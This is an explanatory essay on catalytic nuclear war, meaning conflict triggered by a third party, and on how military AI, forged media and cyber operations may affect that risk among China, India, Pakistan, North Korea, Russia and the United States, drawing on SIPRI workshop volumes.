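# AI and catalytic nuclear risk in Southern Asia and East Asia

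## What catalytic nuclear war is and where three nuclear rivals meet

Catalytic nuclear war is a nuclear war that a third party sets off between two states. The term comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts or speeds up a reaction between other substances and is itself unchanged. In the strict sense, the third party deliberately provokes the war and hopes to stay out of it. In the broad sense, the third party need not intend a war. It can be any state, group or person outside the two rivals whose act, or supposed act, starts or worsens their crisis.

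No catalytic nuclear war has occurred. American strategists described the possibility around 1960, and it has drawn new interest because artificial intelligence (AI) may make it easier to fake an attack and harder to identify in time who was responsible. That would matter most where three or more nuclear-armed states face one another, as China, India and Pakistan do in Southern Asia and China, North Korea, the United States and Russia do in East Asia.

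### Cold War origins

One of those strategists was Herman Kahn, founder of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, Kahn (1962) listed ten troubles he expected if nuclear weapons spread to many countries. The tenth was "Catalytic and Anonymous War". Some states would be able to aggravate a crisis between two other powers, or start a war between them, for their own purposes. Kahn asked how a nation should react if missiles from submarines destroyed two of its cities and several countries owned submarines of that type. Presumably it could not tell who had fired. If it had one obvious enemy, a third power might run less risk in firing, since the enemy would be blamed. Suitcase bombs would give private groups the same opportunity.

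This reflected what people then called the "Nth country" problem, the Nth country being the next to get the bomb. When Kahn wrote, four states had tested one: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. The strategic studies scholar James Johnson writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off an exchange between the two superpowers. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published Donald Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* in 1962. Today's four Asian nuclear powers are all Nth countries in this sense. China first tested in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

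The economist Thomas Schelling complained that novelists had been more explicit in print than analysts about how a war might start by accident or mischief. His *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) retells the plot of Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, in which Albania bombs Naples, a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel Aviv, the Americans and British make gestures at Cairo, Cairo bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. He thought this sequence might be too easy. He argued that accidents do not cause wars, because somebody still has to decide to fight, and that the useful question is what would make a government decide in a hurry.

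His answer was a government's fear of losing its weapons. A government that expects a surprise attack to destroy its nuclear forces on the ground has to fire on the first ambiguous evidence. A government whose forces can survive an attack (in hardened silos, on mobile missiles or in submarines) has what strategists call a second-strike capability, meaning it can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. It can therefore take a few minutes to check whether an explosion was an accident or the work of a third party. Its rival knows this and so has less reason to panic. If Schelling was right, the success of a catalytic plot depends more on whether the victim's forces can survive an attack than on how clever the plotter is.

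There were other reasons to doubt that the plot could work. The instigator in Kahn's version needs a nuclear weapon, which few states and no terrorist group had. It also has to stay hidden afterwards from two governments with strong motives to find it. And unlike a chemical catalyst, a state that borders the war would not come out of it unchanged. Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, notes that many considered the concept unworkable, but argues that AI has made it more plausible.

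The absence of a catalytic war so far is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Kahn guessed in 1962 that the international system might have thirty or forty years before it reached breaking point, and that period ended by 2002. But if the chance of a catalytic war had been a constant 1 per cent a year since he wrote, the odds of avoiding one for the sixty-four years to 2026 would still have been slightly better than even.

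### Instigators, allies and unwitting triggers

Kahn's third party deliberately tries to make the two rivals fight. This is catalytic war in the strict sense, and it is very hard for outsiders to prove because the evidence lies in the instigator's intentions, which the instigator has taken care to hide.

An ally or supplier may sell one rival missiles, pass it satellite images, or promise to fight on its side. Even if it fears a war between the two, its help can embolden the recipient and lead the other state to believe it faces two enemies when it had planned for one. The help is catalytic only if the rivals would not have escalated in the same way without it.

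Some actors trigger a crisis without intending to cause a war between states. A militant group that bombs a convoy in Kashmir may want to hurt India and embarrass Pakistan without thinking about nuclear weapons. A person who posts a fake video for money or amusement may not think about the consequences at all. Such cases are catalytic only in the broad sense of the term. They are probably the most common of the three kinds, since they require neither a strategy nor a nuclear weapon.

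The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" in a different sense. In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), he describes a "catalytic posture", in which a state with a small arsenal tries to get a powerful patron to intervene on its behalf by hinting that it may reveal or use its weapons. His examples are Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, each for part of its nuclear history. Such a state usually hopes that the patron will end the fight, whereas in catalytic war an outsider draws two rivals into one. Both can occur in the same crisis if a patron arrives to restrain its client and the other side mistakes it for a second attacker.

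Much of the nuclear danger in Asia involves no third party. Inadvertent escalation results from deliberate military acts whose nuclear consequences nobody intended. The usual concern is dual-capable missiles, which can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that an attacker who destroys such missiles in a conventional war may also destroy part of its enemy's nuclear force, and that a state that detects one in flight cannot tell which kind of warhead it carries. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all field them, as does every nuclear power in the two Asian regions except the United States. A war that began this way would be between two states, so evidence about it is of little use for understanding catalysts.

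### Four conditions and a formula

For a third party to bring about a nuclear war, four things have to happen in order.

1. A third party acts, or one of the rivals believes that it has acted.
2. The victim cannot attribute the act in time, or blames its rival. (Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, launch, intrusion or forgery.)
3. The victim retaliates before it is sure.
4. The exchange that follows turns nuclear.

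Because each step matters only if the earlier ones have occurred, the risk is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(catalytic nuclear war) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

The figures below are invented and serve only to show how the arithmetic works. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The example covers one pair of rivals over one year and assumes at most one third-party act.

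| Invented case | Third party acts | Wrong or late attribution | Hasty retaliation | Turns nuclear | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Forgeries become more convincing | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 6 in 10,000 |
| Forgeries improve, and leaders grow warier | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Investigators get faster and better | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
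| Cheap tools multiply third-party acts | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 15 in 10,000 |

Doubling any one factor doubles the result. As the third case shows, a new technology need not raise the risk. A flood of forgeries may make attribution harder but also teach governments to distrust what they see, and the two effects can cancel. Technology can also raise several factors at once, in which case the increases multiply.

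The factors also differ in how far they can still rise. In this example, the probability of wrong attribution starts at 0.30 and can grow a little more than threefold before it reaches certainty. The last factor, the probability that leaders cross the nuclear threshold, starts at 0.05 and could grow twentyfold. Leaders' reluctance to cross that threshold therefore reduces the risk the most here, and losing it would increase the risk the most.

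Kahn's scenario and the modern ones are hard to bring about for different reasons. In Kahn's, the third party opens by destroying two cities with nuclear missiles, so the fourth condition is almost certain to be met once the victim strikes back. The obstacle is the first condition, because someone must be willing to launch such an attack and have the missiles to do it. A forged video or a small drone removes most of that obstacle. But a crisis that begins with a video must escalate through many steps before anyone uses a nuclear weapon, and leaders can stop at any of them.

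### Who faces whom

Kristensen and Korda estimate the January 2026 arsenals as follows. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The rest are in storage and would need some preparation before use.

| State | Stockpile | Of which deployed | Declared position on first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Reserves first use; a revision of November 2024 appeared to widen the circumstances |
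| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Reserves first use, including in defence of allies |
| China | 620 | 34 | Pledges no first use |
| India | 190 | 12 | Pledges no first use, with an exception for major chemical or biological attack |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | No pledge; plans for battlefield nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | A law of 2022 provides for first use |

Both nuclear rivalries in Southern Asia involve India, which disputes Kashmir with Pakistan and a long Himalayan border with China, and has fought wars with both. China and Pakistan are partners, and The New Indian Express notes that Pakistan's missile programme has had significant Chinese help. Each is therefore the obvious third party in a crisis between India and the other. Much of the policy discussion nonetheless treats the region as a contest between two countries, a habit that SIPRI's *Nuclear trends in South Asia*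 sets out to correct.

The rivalries intensify one another. India's modernisation programme increasingly focuses on weapons that can reach targets throughout China, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), though India also continues to plan against Pakistan. Pakistan must account for every Indian missile, whatever its intended target. Some analysts also include American weapons and China's fears of them, and call the whole sequence a strategic chain.

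Pakistan's doctrine sets the loosest limits of the three on when nuclear use might begin. Under what it calls full-spectrum deterrence, Pakistan has built the short-range Nasr missile for use against advancing Indian troops, to offset India's larger conventional army. In September 2025 it also signed a mutual defence agreement with Saudi Arabia, and its defence minister suggested that Pakistan's nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis. Reporters also quoted him as saying that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar" of the pact, so the pact's meaning remains unclear.

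Every nuclear rivalry in East Asia involves the United States. It faces China mainly over Taiwan, which China claims and the United States arms but has no treaty obligation to defend. It also faces North Korea on a peninsula where the war of 1950–53 ended with an armistice but no peace treaty. Its third rival is Russia, which moved a ballistic missile submarine and a guided-missile submarine from its Northern Fleet to the Pacific in 2025. North Korea has had a defence treaty with China since 1961 and signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in 2024. Japan and South Korea have American security guarantees and no nuclear weapons of their own.

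Those guarantees increase the number of governments that could draw the United States and China into a nuclear crisis that neither had started. The crisis could begin with a clash set off by a decision in Seoul, Tokyo or Taipei, or with a North Korean attack on any of its neighbours. Southern Asia has fewer states that could draw others into a crisis this way, but it has more armed groups that have set off crises before.

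The table's count of deployed warheads matters for the third condition. India and Pakistan hold about 360 warheads between them, and Kristensen and Korda count only about 12 as deployed, all on one Indian submarine that makes occasional patrols. They are quite uncertain even about that. A government that must first take warheads out of storage and load them on launchers cannot use them within minutes of a provocation, and the delay gives it time to find out who was responsible. Russia and the United States, by contrast, own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert worldwide.

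This is only partly reassuring, because in a crisis leaders may bring the warheads out early, and a state that fears for its storage sites may feel the pressure that Schelling described. The peacetime margin is also shrinking. India now keeps some missiles in sealed canisters, which makes it easier to store them with warheads attached. China appears to be moving towards launch on warning, which means firing after an attack is detected and before it lands. Launch on warning depends on decision time, the part of a missile's flight time left after operators have detected it, assessed it and relayed the warning to leaders.

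No-first-use pledges offer limited protection against a catalyst. A state that wrongly believes its rival has hit it with a nuclear weapon can retaliate without, in its own view, breaking its pledge. A pledge does help somewhat when a crisis begins with a conventional attack or a forgery, provided the other side believes the pledge.

Kahn's anonymous submarine has become more plausible in one respect, because a missile launched from the Indian Ocean or the western Pacific could now belong to more countries than in 1962. The United States, Russia, China and India all operate submarines armed with nuclear ballistic missiles, and Pakistan is testing sea-based weapons. But only a few governments could have launched such a missile, and each would have a great deal to lose if the others found out it was responsible.

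### Where AI enters

AI in this setting mostly means machine learning, software that learns patterns from data. In intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), it sorts satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted signals. This can speed up attribution, but it can also help one side find the other's mobile missiles, which weakens the other side's confidence in its second strike. In early warning, AI helps separate real launches from noise. Decision-support systems sort data, rank targets or suggest options for a human commander, and may hurry a commander who trusts them too much (automation bias). Autonomous aircraft and underwater vehicles carry no crew for an enemy to capture and identify. In cyber operations, AI can help intruders find weak points in a network and help defenders detect intruders. Forged media, such as fake video, audio or satellite images, can meet the first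 condition even if no attack has taken place.

It is uncertain how much of this has reached nuclear forces themselves. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the people and systems through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders and through which leaders restrain them. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning now contributes to many such systems. They report a working assumption that it is used mainly for support tasks such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for launch authority, targeting or advice during a crisis. Because the subject is secret, this remains an assumption. The New Indian Express adds that no nuclear power is known to have delegated launch authority to AI. Even if both claims are right, a forged video or an unidentified drone can reach a head of government without passing through NC3.

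## SIPRI's East Asian volume of 2019

On 6–7 September 2018, SIPRI and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with close ties to the Chinese state, held a workshop in Beijing on AI and nuclear risk in East Asia. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Saalman 2019) collects the essays that came out of it. Of the thirteen contributors, five were from China, three from South Korea, two from Japan, two from Russia and one, the editor Lora Saalman, from the United States.

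SIPRI's 2019 East Asian volume deals mostly with dangers between two rivals, above all China and the United States. A few passages, chiefly on cyberattacks and hacked drones, describe how an outsider could worsen a crisis. The longer arguments about missiles and warning systems still matter for catalytic war because they concern how hastily a government might retaliate if an outsider provoked it.

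### What a workshop can establish

Political, military, technical and academic experts came to Beijing from China, Japan, South Korea, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. They held panel discussions and then split twice into smaller groups, which built crisis scenarios and discussed how military uses of AI might worsen these crises. The list of countries includes neither North Korea nor Taiwan, though a nuclear crisis in East Asia would very likely involve one of them.

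Scenario exercises can show how a chain of events might run and where informed people expect trouble, but not how likely any of it is. In the Beijing scenarios, for instance, participants thought a pre-emptive attack was more likely to come in cyberspace than with nuclear weapons, but they may have been wrong.

Several authors also worked for governments. Nishida Michiru headed the disarmament unit in Japan's foreign ministry, and Liu Yangyue taught at China's National University of Defense Technology. All wrote in a personal capacity, but people in such posts seldom publish what their employers want to keep secret. Saalman thinks the Japanese experts' official positions help explain why they focused on China, Russia and the United States and left Japan's own military AI unclear. The authors had only open sources on North Korea, which Hwang Ji-Hwan of the University of Seoul calls a black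 box.

Even so, fears are useful evidence here. The third condition for catalytic war is that the victim retaliates before it is sure who attacked. Whether it does depends heavily on what its leaders already believe their rival is planning.

### Equaliser or amplifier

Participants described AI as both an equaliser for weak states and an amplifier for strong ones, two views that seem to conflict. Drones, uncrewed submarines and cyber tools cost little compared with a large missile force, yet a weak state can use them to threaten a much richer opponent. Better sensors and faster planning might embolden a strong state to provoke its rivals, or even to attempt a disarming first strike against them.

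Russia illustrates the appeal of the first view. Vasily Kashin, a Moscow-based defence analyst, notes that, measured by purchasing power, Russia's economy in 2018 was 15.7 per cent the size of China's and 19.4 per cent that of the United States. The Russian government therefore had to concentrate its money on a few technologies, and chose AI as one of them. Saalman similarly argues that China's cheap swarms of uncrewed vehicles might offset some of the American advantage in nuclear weapons.

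Which effect is stronger depends partly on how fast lagging countries catch up. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, contrasts the present with 1839, when Britain began the First Opium War with a technological lead over China of decades or even centuries. She thinks a developing country can now match some advances within a year or two. But she also thinks AI may produce a winner-takes-all contest, and she does not say which tendency will prevail.

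Li Xiang, an engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, argued that stability in cyberspace suffers if one power alone has the best AI, because that power can detect intruders, block them and strike back. If its main rival had the same abilities, the two could deter each other. Li expected AI to help defenders more than attackers, because it processes data quickly while a complex attack still needs human planners. That judgement was based on the AI of 2019 and fails if software can plan such attacks.

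Li's case for parity also assumes only two players. Deterrence by retaliation works only if the victim knows whom to retaliate against. Two evenly matched rivals may deter each other without deterring a third party that expects one of them to be blamed for its attack.

### Tracking mobile missiles

Li applies the amplifier argument to China's nuclear forces. China has far fewer warheads than the United States and relies on mobile missiles that are hard to find. Its deterrent works if American planners doubt they could destroy all those missiles in one attack, a doubt Li calls "first-strike uncertainty".

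He fears that AI software that sorts satellite and drone images could reveal how China's missile units deploy, which routes they take and where they launch from. China would then have to keep its weapons on higher alert to be confident of retaliating. Both sides would lean towards striking first, and a crisis between them would become more dangerous.

Li's main technical evidence is a 2017 experiment in which researchers at the University of Missouri trained a neural network on 2,200 satellite images of surface-to-air missile sites and had it search for such sites in China. The network finished in 42 minutes with about 90 per cent accuracy, while a human analyst would have needed nearly 60 hours. But an air-defence site stays in one place and has a recognisable layout, whereas a mobile missile launcher can drive off between two satellite passes or hide in a tunnel. Li also concedes that the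 method had trouble with camouflaged positions.

The weaker side can also use AI. Li suggests using it to plan missile routes around satellite reconnaissance patterns, build better decoys and make submarines quieter. He does not estimate whether AI would help more with finding missiles and submarines or with hiding them, so it is hard to say how much danger it adds.

At sea, software using the same technology can recognise a submarine by its sound. This makes submarines carrying nuclear missiles easier to hunt, which weakens deterrence, but it also helps a navy avoid sinking one by mistake in a conventional war, a classic route to inadvertent escalation. It would also give the victim of an attack by Kahn's anonymous submarine a better chance of learning whose vessel had fired.

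China's nuclear forces have changed a good deal since Li wrote. In 2019, Saalman described the arsenal as growing at a relatively modest pace. SIPRI put it at about 290 warheads that January, and Kristensen and Korda put it at 620 in January 2026. China's apparent move towards launch on warning fits Li's prediction of a higher alert level but does not show that AI was the reason. American missile defences and ordinary satellites would give China much the same motive.

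### The attack that goes unseen

A warning system can raise an alarm when no attack is under way (a false positive) or fail to detect a real attack (a false negative). A false positive occurred in 1983, when a Soviet satellite wrongly reported American missiles and human judgement averted a disaster.

American analysts worry mostly about false positives. Saalman reviewed 904 Chinese-language articles, papers and books on AI and autonomy, and concluded that Chinese analysts are much more concerned about false negatives. They fear that a fast, stealthy and precise American strike would arrive before China's systems recognised it. One source of this fear is Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an American programme for hitting distant targets quickly with non-nuclear weapons. Russian analysts have similar concerns.

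Trying to avoid a missed attack can produce a false alarm, and vice versa. Suppose a warning system scores every signal from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembles an attack, and sounds the alarm at 90. If its operators lower the threshold to 70, it will detect more stealthy missiles but also mistake more harmless objects for missiles. Better sensors and software can reduce both errors, and Saalman accepts that China might feel safer if it could see more. But she worries that fear of a missed attack will lead China to automate parts of its command system, and that the automation will produce a false alarm.

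Saalman's evidence for this is suggestive. China's 2015 military strategy included the phrase "rapid response". The 2019 version did not, but she still found the idea in technical papers, which hardly ever discussed keeping a human in the loop (requiring a person's approval before the system acts). However, most such papers are by engineers working on guidance and control, so the omission is little evidence of who in Beijing would authorise a launch.

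In a second survey, Saalman read more than 300 Chinese papers on hypersonic glide vehicles, which separate from a rocket and manoeuvre towards their targets at more than five times the speed of sound. Many applied neural networks to steering the vehicles. Only one focused on intercepting them, whereas a decade earlier Chinese researchers had written mainly about countermeasures. The problem of dual-capable missiles arises here too, because China had not made clear whether its glide vehicles would carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

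In *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks*, a more recent essay series from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), Jingdong Yuan describes the Chinese armed forces' strategic pivot towards "military intelligentisation", the Chinese term for building AI into the forces. This bears out Saalman's general expectation of where the Chinese armed forces were heading, but not her specific fear about automated nuclear command.

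The fear of false negatives concerns what the United States might do to China, so by itself it involves only two countries. But it would also help a third party that forged evidence of an attack, because a government afraid of missing a real attack will act on less convincing evidence.

### Cai's complex strategic stability

In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union defined strategic stability as a relationship in which neither side had an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike. Cai thinks this definition is now too narrow, because conventional weapons, cyber operations, economic ties and technology also affect whether great powers fight, and because many more governments and groups can upset the balance. She writes that third parties found it difficult to influence the balance between the two camps during the Cold War. She calls the new condition "complex strategic stability".

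Cai lists five ways AI could affect it. The last column of the table gives the outsiders she mentions for each.

| Effect | What AI changes | Outsiders mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment of nuclear weapons | Missile tracking, early warning, missile defence and command become faster and more accurate | Hackers who corrupt missile-tracking software |
| Enhancement of conventional forces | Commanders see more of the battlefield, and weapons can select their own targets | Terrorists with autonomous weapons |
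| Penetration of strategic capabilities | AI raises a country's economic and technological strength as a whole | None, though catching up becomes quicker |
| Behavioural risk | Conventional and nuclear war become harder to tell apart, force costs fewer lives, and rivals misread each other | Hackers who interfere with a drone |
| Psychological anxiety | States fear falling behind, losing status or living under rules that others wrote | Militias, criminals and terrorists outside any treaty |

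Some of these changes could improve stability. Better missile tracking, for example, might reassure both sides that no attack is coming. Cai nevertheless concludes that AI's effect will be negative in most cases.

Her wider definition makes it hard to say what would prove the theory wrong. Under the 1990 definition, an analyst can at least try to calculate whether either side could disarm the other. Once stability also depends on energy, diplomatic influence and scientific progress, almost any event can count as evidence for or against it. The wider definition is still useful for studying catalytic war because it allows for more than two players.

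Chinese policy has since moved somewhat closer to this broader view. In an essay for APLN, Tianjiao Jiang writes that China's 2025 white paper signals a more active interest in governing AI, space and cyber technologies where they overlap.

### Allies, drones and shorter decisions

One participant in Beijing suggested treating every state in the region as equivalent to a nuclear power, whether or not it had nuclear weapons, because each affects regional stability. This is an exaggeration if taken literally, since a state without nuclear weapons, such as South Korea, cannot retaliate with them, though it can certainly frighten a nuclear-armed state.

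Su Fei, a SIPRI researcher, explains that the South Korean army planned its "Dronebot" unit mainly to watch North Korea's nuclear and missile sites, but that the unit could also attack with swarms of drones in a war. If effective, the unit could weaken North Korea's confidence in its deterrent. The United States could then face a nuclear crisis that its ally's drones had helped to create. South Korea would be a third party to the American–North Korean rivalry in the broad sense, although it would also be a combatant with its own quarrel with North Korea.

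Su judged that technical constraints still limited the nuclear implications of AI in both Koreas. Estimates of North Korea's drone fleet varied widely, from 300 in a report for the United Nations to 1,000 among South Korean experts. Hwang found that South Korea's military lacked data, investment and specialists for machine learning, and that North Korean research mostly imitated foreign work.

The Japanese contributors are more concerned about American protection. Arie Koichi, of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, argues that AI in conventional and nuclear forces could undermine extended deterrence, the American promise to defend Japan and South Korea with nuclear weapons if necessary. He wants both countries included in consultations about these technologies. He also warns that China, Russia or the United States might have an incentive to strike first in a severe crisis if AI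 made its own retaliatory forces more vulnerable.

Vadim Kozyulin, of the PIR Center in Moscow, concentrates on speed. AI drastically cuts the time needed to analyse military data, so he expects armed forces to hand over more and more of their data collection, processing and operations to software. Reaction times shrink and decisions become rushed, a problem he calls "strategic time pressure". At first an operator tells the software what to do at every step. Later the software works out how to get from one step to the next, and eventually it receives only an objective, such as securing an area. Kozyulin compares the result with stock trading, where people set priorities and programs make thousands of trades a day. A commander might eventually choose from AI-written scenarios and press a start button.

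This argument bears most directly on catalytic war of all the volume's arguments about two-sided escalation. Investigators need time to discover that a third party carried out an attack, and if commanders have only minutes to choose from the menu of options, they may find out too late.

### Hackers and hijacked drones

None of the volume's first twelve chapters describes a third party setting off a nuclear war between two other states, though Liu and Cai come closest.

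Liu first explains why investigators can often identify the state behind a major cyberattack. In 2019 an attack with strategic consequences needed rare skills, unknown software flaws, rehearsals and good intelligence about the target. Few organisations had all of these, so the list of suspects was short. His example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities.

Machine learning could lengthen the list. If programs can find the flaws, avoid detection and adapt the attack to its target, a small group or even one hacker might do what previously took a state. The sophistication of an attack would then reveal much less about who was behind it. Liu expects that attribution would become harder and severe attacks might multiply. The first two factors in the previous section's four-condition formula would then rise. With the invented figures used there, raising the chance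 of a third-party act from 0.10 to 0.50 and the chance of wrong or late attribution from 0.30 to 0.60 would increase the yearly risk tenfold, to 30 in 10,000.

Liu also describes the opposite effect, in which machine learning can help investigators spot code fragments that resemble earlier malware and help defenders block an attack before it does harm. Attackers may respond by feeding misleading data to the defenders' software. He considers the overall effect unclear, which is reasonable since many of these changes work against one another.

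Private companies may also assign blame before governments do. In January 2019, journalists covering South Korea's Unification Ministry received a fake press invitation containing malware. ESTsecurity, a software company in Seoul, attributed it to North Korea while the ministry was still investigating, according to Su. In a nuclear crisis, an early accusation like this could be wrong, and it could pressure leaders to retaliate before their own investigators had finished.

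Cai gives a more concrete example, in which one state sends a drone to spy on another. Someone hacks or jams the drone, and it crashes or explodes. The state being spied on takes this for an attack by the drone's owner and retaliates. If the hacker belongs to neither state, the case meets the first three conditions for catalytic war. Cai does not explain why a dispute over a drone would turn nuclear, and governments have plenty of less drastic ways to respond.

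An intrusion into nuclear forces would leave leaders fewer steps at which they could stop. Cai writes that malicious actors might exploit weaknesses in AI to enter nuclear weapon systems without the owner's knowledge, though she does not say what they would do once inside. When APLN surveyed its members, who are experts in the region, they identified cyberattacks on NC3 as the greatest emerging threat.

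## SIPRI's South Asian volume and final report of 2020

SIPRI held its South Asian workshop in Colombo, Sri Lanka, on 25–26 February 2019. On the second day, Indian aircraft bombed Balakot in Pakistan. Petr Topychkanov (2020), a Russian researcher at SIPRI, edited the resulting book, which has the same title as the East Asian volume. Of its eight authors, two each are from India, Russia and Sri Lanka, one each is from Pakistan and the Netherlands, and none is from China.

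The contributors did not endorse the claim that AI might set off a nuclear war between India and either Pakistan or China in the foreseeable future. But most agreed that bringing AI into Indian and Pakistani nuclear forces could affect strategic stability, and a majority wanted governments to start reducing the risk now.

They based this conclusion on India and Pakistan having few military uses of AI, so it weakens as the two countries adopt more. It also has little bearing on forgery by outsiders, since a fake video can deceive a government that has no military AI.

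### Five rungs

Topychkanov asks what AI would do at each stage of a war in the region. He uses an escalation ladder, a list of steps from a dispute to nuclear war, and cites a 2011 study by Rodney Jones for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

| Rung | What the two sides do | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement and rivalry | Manoeuvre and send military signals | Autonomous ISR helps leaders judge the rival's actions; deploying dual-capable weapons, some of them autonomous, serves as a signal |
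| "Hot" warfare | Carry out covert operations or surgical strikes | ISR supports the operations; combat drones play a key part in attacks |
| Conventional war | Mobilise forces and put nuclear forces on precautionary alert | The same, with heavier reliance on nuclear early warning and strategic command systems |
| Major conventional war | Mobilise completely, bomb military targets and go to full nuclear alert | The same as on the rung below |
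| Nuclear use | Anything from a demonstration shot to all-out attacks on cities | Early warning, missile defence, nuclear command and any autonomous parts of the arsenal all come into full use |

He found it hard to see a central role for AI in most of this. China, India and Pakistan were only beginning to introduce it into strategic weapons, and they might need decades to acquire some of the systems he had in mind. Until then, AI would mainly support people who were already fighting for other reasons.

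A real crisis might also skip rungs, leaving leaders fewer points at which to stop. Topychkanov notes that nuclear signalling in earlier crises may have begun during the "hot" stage or even before it, and that some experts fear Pakistan and India could use short-range nuclear weapons early in a war.

The ladder describes escalation between two sides. An outsider would probably find the second rung the easiest to exploit, because states hide their part in covert operations. A drone raid by an outsider could look much like one by the rival, and the rival's denial would do little to convince the state that was attacked.

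### Immature sensors and ambiguous vehicles

Topychkanov considers two dangers more immediate. One is that new autonomous sensors for surveillance, early warning and missile defence will raise false alarms. Because the adversary is so close, a government might believe a faulty report and use its nuclear forces pre-emptively.

Leaders are more likely to believe a false alarm when they already expect an attack. In an example with invented figures, a sensor never misses an attack and gives one false alarm a year. If the chance of a real attack in an ordinary week is 1 in 100,000, false alarms outnumber true ones by about 1,900 to one, and a sensible leader waits. If leaders in a crisis put the chance of attack that week at 1 in 10, they will calculate that the same alarm is more than 80 per cent likely to be real. A third party who wanted a government to believe a false warning would therefore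 do best to send it during a crisis.

The other danger comes from dual-capable autonomous vehicles. Topychkanov writes that China, India or Pakistan might fear a surprise nuclear attack if one or both of the others deployed them. This is one of the few places in the volume where having more than two rivals changes the problem. If India detected an uncrewed submarine near its coast, it might not know whether the vessel was Chinese or Pakistani. A wrong guess would put India in a crisis that neither neighbour had intended, with a country that had done nothing.

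### Pakistan's fear of a first strike

Saima Aman Sial, of the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, writes that missiles take very little time to fly between India and Pakistan, and that India's proximity makes Pakistan's nuclear forces harder to hide and easier to hit. Because Pakistan fears a pre-emptive Indian strike, she thinks it needs technology that improves its early warning and helps its leaders decide faster.

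Sial believes India has moved towards counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces. She points to the five regiments of Russian S-400 air defences that India agreed to buy for $5.2 billion, its two domestic missile-defence programmes, its air-launched cruise missiles, and a test on 27 March 2019 in which it shot down one of its own satellites. In a disarming attack, accurate missiles would destroy most of Pakistan's weapons and the defences would stop the few that survived. AI would help find mobile launchers and recognise targets. She imagines a scenario in which India destroys a Pakistani military satellite. Both countries then ready their nuclear forces and have less time to decide.

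Some of this is a worst-case reading. Sial takes the satellite test as proof that India can also hit long-range missiles, but a satellite follows a predictable orbit, while a missile can be launched without notice. India also has reason to want air and missile defences against China. Sial does acknowledge that secrecy makes states respond to what they imagine a rival has done with AI, which may differ from what it has done.

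Sial's account of who holds Pakistan's warheads is more reassuring. The prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, and its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, keeps the warheads. The commanders of the strategic forces hold the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them. This separation guards against accidental or unauthorised use and would slow retaliation after a provocation by an unknown party. She expects the separation to end for weapons at sea, because a submarine has to carry the warhead and the missile together.

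On visits to the Strategic Plans Division, Sial saw some of the software that controls entry to its buildings. Such systems use fingerprints, retinal scans and facial recognition. Pakistan's national command centre also has what she calls a "fully automated" support system, which shows leaders the state of their strategic forces around the clock. As she describes it, the system does not launch anything. Topychkanov could not determine how much AI the system contains. Sial thinks Pakistan's political leaders will keep the final decision to launch, however little time they have.

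### India's caution and the missing neighbour

The Indian chapters differ in how quickly they expect AI to change warfare. Kritika Roy, of the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, describes great ambition but slow progress. In June 2018, a defence ministry task force recommended that India become a significant power in military AI, and its list of fields included nuclear warfare. Roy nonetheless expects India to take many years to put machine learning into its most critical systems, because its procurement officials avoid risk. India's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics had by then worked on strategic applications for at least two decades, but neither Indian author names any of its products as directly linked to nuclear forces.

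Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired rear admiral, thinks swarms of small drones carrying new "nanoenergetic" explosives could soon do as much damage as a primitive atomic bomb. This seems far-fetched, because the Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Kulshrestha cites a forecast that the new materials could match existing explosives at as little as a hundredth of the weight, but a swarm would still have to carry about 150 tonnes of them to equal that force. Accurate drones would waste less explosive power than one large bomb, but they would still need a great deal.

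His proposal for robotic sentinels on India's disputed borders is more practical, and South Korean companies have already built similar machines. Topychkanov warns that sentinels could make fighting more likely. Their sensors might give a false alarm that nobody has time to check, or the other side might take their arrival as preparation for an attack.

Indian writers also object to the term "South Asia" in discussions of nuclear weapons, because it leaves out China, the threat that worries India most. Topychkanov largely accepts this in his introduction. The term suits Pakistan, whose nuclear doctrine centres on India, better than it suits India, which has to deter both Pakistan and China. Roy adds that India also worries about the growing partnership between China and Pakistan.

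The objection matters for arms control. Topychkanov explains that Pakistan would like a nuclear arms agreement with India, but India is more concerned about China's arsenal and is unlikely to seek one. China, in turn, shows no interest in exchanging nuclear data with India. The volume only partly corrects for the omission of China, which appears in the escalation ladder and in the two nearer dangers but has no chapter of its own.

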